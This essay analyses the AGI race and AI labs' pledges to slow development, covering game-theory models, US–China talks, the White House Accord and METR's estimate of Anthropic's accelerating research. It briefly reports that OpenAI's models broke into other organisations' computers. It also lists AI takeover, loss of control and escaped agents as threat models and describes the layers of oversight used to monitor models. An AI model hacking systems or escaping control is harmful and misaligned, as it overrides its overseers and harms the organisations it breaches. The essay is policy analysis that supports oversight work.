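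Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can protect the public. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability eight months after the frontier does, the public has about eight months to prepare, and nobody can recall the models once their weights are released.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out a simple model of the choice facing the United States and China. Each country picks a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing what the other will pick. Accelerating means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first.

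The winning country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting the technology later. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 20% for x.

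| This country | The other country | Expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 |

If one country keeps to the baseline pace, the other can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24 in the example. If this gain is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than c, each country does best by matching the other's pace, as in a stag hunt.

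The model assumes that one country's acceleration creates all the danger, so a second country adds none by joining in. A country's best reply to a rival that accelerates is therefore to accelerate too, which is close to Bessent's position. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made disaster more likely. With c at 10, a country would do better to stay at the baseline pace if joining the race added more than 24 to the cost.

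Deadlock can't arise in the model either. Joint restraint is always better than a joint race by exactly c, so the countries always want a deal, and the only question is whether they would keep it.

In another version, AGI might arrive in any round, and if one country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round. Suppose c is 10, and ignore what the countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the deal expects 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later, compared with 60 for keeping the deal. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives within the round is above about 42%. A round lasts as long as the other country needs to notice and respond, so quick detection shortens the round and could sustain a deal until AGI seemed very close.

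### Is it a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

A rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack the leader's data centers before the project is finished. It might hold off if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought it could still win. But if the race is close enough for the rival to think that, the leader can't be sure of winning either.

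The leading country might also lose control of an AI strong enough to defeat any army. Its lead would be decisive only if capabilities jumped so fast that other states couldn't keep up, which would also leave safety researchers very little time. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

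For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think each state would rather hold back with its rival than race alone. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. In the RAND example with c at 30, it would have to be more than 80% sure. Both examples are stag hunts, so people can agree that the problem is one of trust and still disagree about how much trust a deal needs.

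Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control, the United States should go ahead. A deal would change that choice only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

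Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough assurance, because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. But they expect arms control for AI in general to fail. This is a problem for the labs' proposals, since pacing would apply to general-purpose models that companies both sell and use in their own research. The project Katzke and Futerman want to ban may not be separate from the products they think are too hard to control.

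The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in any country's interest. They list five ways that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of obedient AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. A reader can reject some of these and still accept the conclusion. If racing added an independent 5% chance of each, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

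Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being first would let a country dominate the rest, and whether others are racing. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible. A country's own behaviour also affects what its opponent does. Arbel and Tokson similarly warn that each side may see the other's investment as a threat and respond by speeding up. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025, they didn't think an AGI race had begun. That view is harder to maintain after this year's progress.

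One argument for speed is that safety researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. If so, eight extra months with today's models might help them less than eight months with the next ones. That would reduce the benefit of a slowdown, though researchers could still use the extra time to understand the models they have.

People who want to race and people who don't disagree mostly about the values that go into a model like RAND's. Katzke and Futerman think the danger, c, is very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, and also suspect that the winner's advantage, A − B, is smaller than racers believe. Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead implies that B is very low, whereas RAND assumes that the loser still gains something. If B were −20 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 36, and the case with c at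 30 would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about racing if they differ on how bad it would be to lose.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two governments have started to talk about AI risks, but no step they have announced limits how fast their labs can develop AI. They agreed to hold talks during President Trump's visit to China in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

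Both governments accepted the idea during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A hotline might stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it wouldn't show whether the other country's labs had slowed down.

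At that summit Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reluctance makes it hard to blame China alone for the lack of a deal. But Xi's remark doesn't show that China would accept a limit on the pace of AI development, and any country that is behind has something to gain from persuading the country ahead to slow down.

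Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Before the meeting, he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could be more useful than the military agreement for a later deal on the pace of AI development, which would need measurements that both sides accept.

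Mistrust remains a serious obstacle. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe American accusations of AI theft as one source of it. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a slowdown that preserves the American lead if they see it as a way to hold their country back.

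There is less evidence of what Chinese labs want. The chief executives who endorsed pacing in September all run labs owned by American companies. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index publishes its own safety framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging what limits those companies would accept. Their efforts to copy American models show that they want to catch up, but a lab that would welcome a joint slowdown might do the same while waiting for one.

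### Is China an excuse?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race can give labs a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Labs and lobbyists have used China to argue against a wide range of rules. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI told the government that some copyright rules would hurt America's chances in the race. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China".

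The argument is stronger against some rules than others. A cap on capabilities or a ban on using AI for research would slow development directly, so either could use up the American lead. Losing access to training data might slow a lab too. But publishing a safety policy takes almost no time away from research. An audit that delayed a release by a month would cost the lab sales, but the lab could keep working on its next model, so the US would not necessarily lose any of its lead.

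Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies need to build AGI before authoritarian states do. They may believe it, and it is also convenient for their companies. Outsiders can test whether they do by looking at which rules each company opposes and how well it protects its models from theft. A lab that fears China should be willing to pay for strong security and to accept audits that cost it money without slowing its research.

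## Have the labs slowed down when they said they would?

A promise to slow down is a useful test of a lab if outsiders can tell whether the promise applies and the lab has to give something up to keep it. A lab that wants a slowdown should then keep its promise, while one that would rather win should look for a way to avoid keeping it. Most of the labs' statements since 2018 don't provide such a test, because some weren't binding and others depended on events that haven't happened.

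### Two older promises

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

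Keeping this promise would mean giving up first place, which a lab that cared mainly about winning would never do. A lab would lose little by it if it didn't much mind a rival winning (low "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' model).

OpenAI has never announced that the clause applied, and it is hard to say whether it should have. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will fully automate its own improvement before the end of 2028 at about 60%. That is close to the Charter's trigger, although Clark wasn't talking about Anthropic alone, and such an AI might fall short of AGI in other ways. OpenAI would also have to decide that Anthropic was careful enough and was ahead of OpenAI. Since the two labs are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI can reasonably say that Anthropic isn't ahead. The clause has no rule for a tie, so two careful labs could both make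 this promise sincerely and still race each other to AGI.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became capable enough to need safeguards that the policy required but the company didn't yet have. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this pledge. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections against helping people make biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with those protections, which was consistent with the pledge. A lab that would otherwise have to pause has a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time. But Anthropic set the thresholds itself and judged whether its own models had reached them.

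The company rewrote the pledge in February 2026. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

If a new model were ready but its safeguards needed another four months, Anthropic's 2023 pledge would have required it to wait. The 2026 version promises a delay only if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and considers the risk significant. The new promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when labs have the most reason to release models before their safeguards are ready.

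This change fits the weak claim, that labs want to slow down together but can't. In several of the models described earlier, a lab that holds back alone gives up a lot and makes the world hardly any safer. The change also fits the strong claim, since a lab that never wanted to make sacrifices for a pause would drop the promise before keeping it required large ones.

### Offers that depended on everyone else

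At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor joined. They were answering a hypothetical question, and neither promised that his company would do anything.

Anthropic made a firmer offer in June, saying it would join a coordinated slowdown if its rivals verifiably slowed down too. *When AI builds itself*, the paper behind the offer, describes how much the company already relied on AI to build AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

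Anthropic was offering to limit something that was already helping it, so the offer meant more than a promise to give up something useless. But it kept using AI this way while it waited for the other labs. The terms were also vague enough that if OpenAI had slowed by a fifth in July, Anthropic could have replied that this was too little, or that Google hadn't slowed down.

On July 28, employees of frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to help develop the tools for it. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, so their employers could speed up without contradicting the statement. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment on the statement, writing that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate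 before the government got involved.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei went further on September 12, writing that AI companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He committed Anthropic to only one of the three steps in his plan, embedded evaluators. The other two, coordination among democracies and then worldwide coordination, depended on other people.

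Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but he gave no numerical limit on the speed of development. Anthropic could therefore give the evaluators access, keep every commitment in the essay and still continue to speed up development.

He also wrote that he hadn't supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models a "gold mine" for safety research. By that reasoning, the case for slowing down should get stronger with each new generation of models, and outsiders can hold him to that.

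Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This committed OpenAI only to the evaluators. Musk agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and Hassabis also replied in support, but neither man bound his company to a limit or a date. All four men's statements later became evidence in the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit, so even an endorsement carried some legal risk.

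Both companies that promised to admit evaluators did so within about ten weeks. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team in October, and OpenAI began its narrower pilots in November. METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so his promise partly made an existing trial permanent.

The global step was the vaguest part of the plan. Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He argued that a country gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast. If that is true of countries, it should be at least partly true of companies, and a leading lab could try slowing down alone.

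### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new term for AI. Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

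1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

This commitment is broader than Amodei's because it also covers Google, Meta and Musk's company. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. The third layer is also weaker than the embedded evaluators Amodei asked for, who have desks and company laptops, because an outside auditor might visit only once a year.

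The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company would have signed whether it wanted to avoid regulation or to take a first step towards a slowdown. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could make it easier for them to discuss the pace of development later.

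### Anthropic's first limits on its own speed

In November Amodei published his second essay, with five principles for a law. By then Anthropic had adopted the 14-day rule, under which it waits two weeks before using a new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The rule was the first commitment in the series to require an immediate slowdown.

The 14-day rule probably doesn't slow Anthropic much. Suppose the company trains a new frontier model every 90 days, and each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. Using the older model for 14 days would set Anthropic back about two and a third days, or 2.6% of its progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would reduce progress by 11% to 17%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day rule would reduce progress by 8%, and the legal version by a third to a half. A fixed waiting period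 therefore slows progress more as AI does more of the research, which is a good feature in a rule against recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January. That may be the larger sacrifice, but how large depends on when pretraining would otherwise have started. In the meantime, the company can use the same computers to do reinforcement learning or serve customers.

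Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as ones that "we hope to formalize over time", so the company can still drop them fairly easily. He believes AI can be built safely, and he promised almost in passing that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Stopping would be an enormous step, but the promise depends on what the company believes, which no outsider can check.

His proposals for the law would burden Anthropic more. He wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than a federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with that law to protect companies from lawsuits. A firm looking for a lenient regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at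 other times it doesn't.

The table separates commitments from endorsements and offers.

| Statement | Kind | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Commitment | A careful rival is close to building AGI first | Stop competing and help the rival |
| Anthropic's original pledge, 2023 | Commitment, since replaced | Safeguards lag behind a model's abilities | Pause training or delay release |
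| Anthropic's revised pledge, February 2026 | Commitment | Anthropic thinks it leads and the risk is significant | Delay development |
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January | Endorsement | Every competitor pauses | Nothing |
| Anthropic's offer, June | Conditional offer | Rivals verifiably slow down | Join them |
| Employees' statement, July | Endorsement | Not specified | Nothing from the companies |
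| Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, September | Commitment | Immediately | Admit outside evaluators |
| Musk's and Hassabis's replies, September | Endorsement | Not specified | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary commitment | Immediately | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule, November | Voluntary commitment | After training each frontier model | Keep it out of capability research for two weeks |

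### Releases and share sales

The three leading labs kept releasing models after September 12. Google released new Gemini 4 models in October, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. On the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu notes that during Altman's speech at that event, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

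None of these releases broke a promise, since no lab had promised to stop releasing models. They are also poor evidence of how fast the labs were working after September. A lab may spend months training and testing a model, so some of those released in November were probably well under way when Amodei published his essay. If the labs had slowed down on September 12, customers might not have seen the effect until 2027.

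OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public, and Altman said it wouldn't do so until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company without public shareholders has fewer people to answer to if it decides to hold back a model, so the delay may make a later slowdown easier. But the delay isn't itself a slowdown, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and it can spend that money on computers just as it could money from the stock market. OpenAI came closer to slowing down when it paused parts of its training after the July break-in, although that pause followed an accident rather than a promise.

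Anthropic went public in November. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it had told investors that it wouldn't pace its development unless the whole industry did. The company had disclosed its concern about safety, but investors also bought shares on the understanding that it wouldn't slow down by itself for long. The 14-day rule and the pretraining delay go slightly beyond what it told them.

### How fast was Anthropic going?

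On November 5, METR published the best outside evidence so far of a frontier lab's actual speed. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can grade.

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models.

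The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. METR could also see the scores of models that Anthropic hadn't released, and the acceleration is much clearer with those included.

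*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, banning AI from Anthropic's research would slow it from twice the old rate to about 1.2 times that rate. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that limiting AI-driven research could undo most of the recent acceleration without stopping anything else.

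The finding has serious weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested the estimate fell either because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look bigger, or because other labs tune their models more closely to the tests. Progress may also be slower on messy real-world work than on tasks with clear answers. METR's staff didn't all agree, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

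Readers can't check the strongest evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it means competition makes a lab's pace harder to verify, because the information that would show how fast the lab is going also protects its lead. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to OpenAI.

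The review also showed that Anthropic had described AI's effect on its research speed differently to the public and to METR. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

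The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself trigger the revised promise to delay, which also depends on Anthropic's lead and its judgment of the risk. A company that wants to avoid a delay still has a reason to be cautious about saying that it is ahead or that the risk is high.

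METR's finding describes the acceleration that Amodei said he was worried about, and it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic kept its September pledge. The review ended 47 days after his essay, and those days make up about an eighth of the period in which METR measured the faster growth. If Anthropic had halved its speed on the day the essay came out, the average for the whole year would have fallen only from 1.9 to about 1.8, far too small a change for METR to detect.

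A promise to slow down needs a baseline. If Anthropic is working at 1.9 times its 2024–2025 rate and slows by a third, it will still be going about 27% faster than it was then. Amodei warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. A reader who took his essay to mean a return to the old pace would be expecting a cut of almost half.

### Why has so little changed?

One explanation is that the leaders don't mean what they say. On this view, they call for a slowdown to win over worried staff, customers and legislators, but don't intend to sacrifice anything for one. Their companies would then make promises with vague conditions, keep them while that is easy, and rewrite them when it becomes hard. Anthropic's revised pledge, the careful wording of its public risk report, and OpenAI's reduced offer to evaluators all fit this pattern. The theory explains less well why Anthropic made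 proposals and accepted limits that required sacrifices, or why it let METR examine it, though a cynic could answer that investors like to hear that a company is speeding up.

If the labs instead face a true coordination problem, we should expect them to keep racing for now, help make a deal possible, and slow down once it binds their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators and published data that might support a common limit. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have given outsiders less evidence to judge them by, because their leaders' endorsements and the Accord set no limit on pace. No lab has yet been offered a deal it could trust.

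A lab's continued releases give little evidence about whether it was insincere about slowing down or sincere but afraid of its rivals. Suppose you think these explanations are equally likely, and that the lab would keep releasing models with a probability of 99% if it was insincere and 95% if it was sincere but afraid. Seeing it release another model should raise your belief in insincerity from 50% to 51%. A refusal to join a fair, enforceable deal would be much stronger evidence. If an insincere lab would refuse 80% of the time and a sincere one 10%, a refusal should raise your belief from 50% to 89%.

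A third possibility is that the labs haven't slowed down because almost nothing they promised required it. This fits what happened between January and October, when companies could honour their statements at any speed. It seems to describe the record accurately, but it doesn't explain why the labs made such undemanding promises. A lab would avoid binding itself alone if it feared losing its place, but also if it never meant to slow down.

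The last explanation is that it is too early to tell. Less than three months have passed since Amodei's essay, and the first limits on Anthropic's own research date only from November. If this explanation is right, a slowdown should show up in 2027, first in internal test scores and then in later or less dramatic releases. METR could check by repeating its review. If Anthropic had halved its speed in mid-September, its average for the year to mid-March would be about 1.4 times the old rate, below METR's current range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the limits took effect only in November, the drop would appear a couple of months later. Enough time will have passed by next summer that a figure still near 1.9 would mean Anthropic had not slowed down much.
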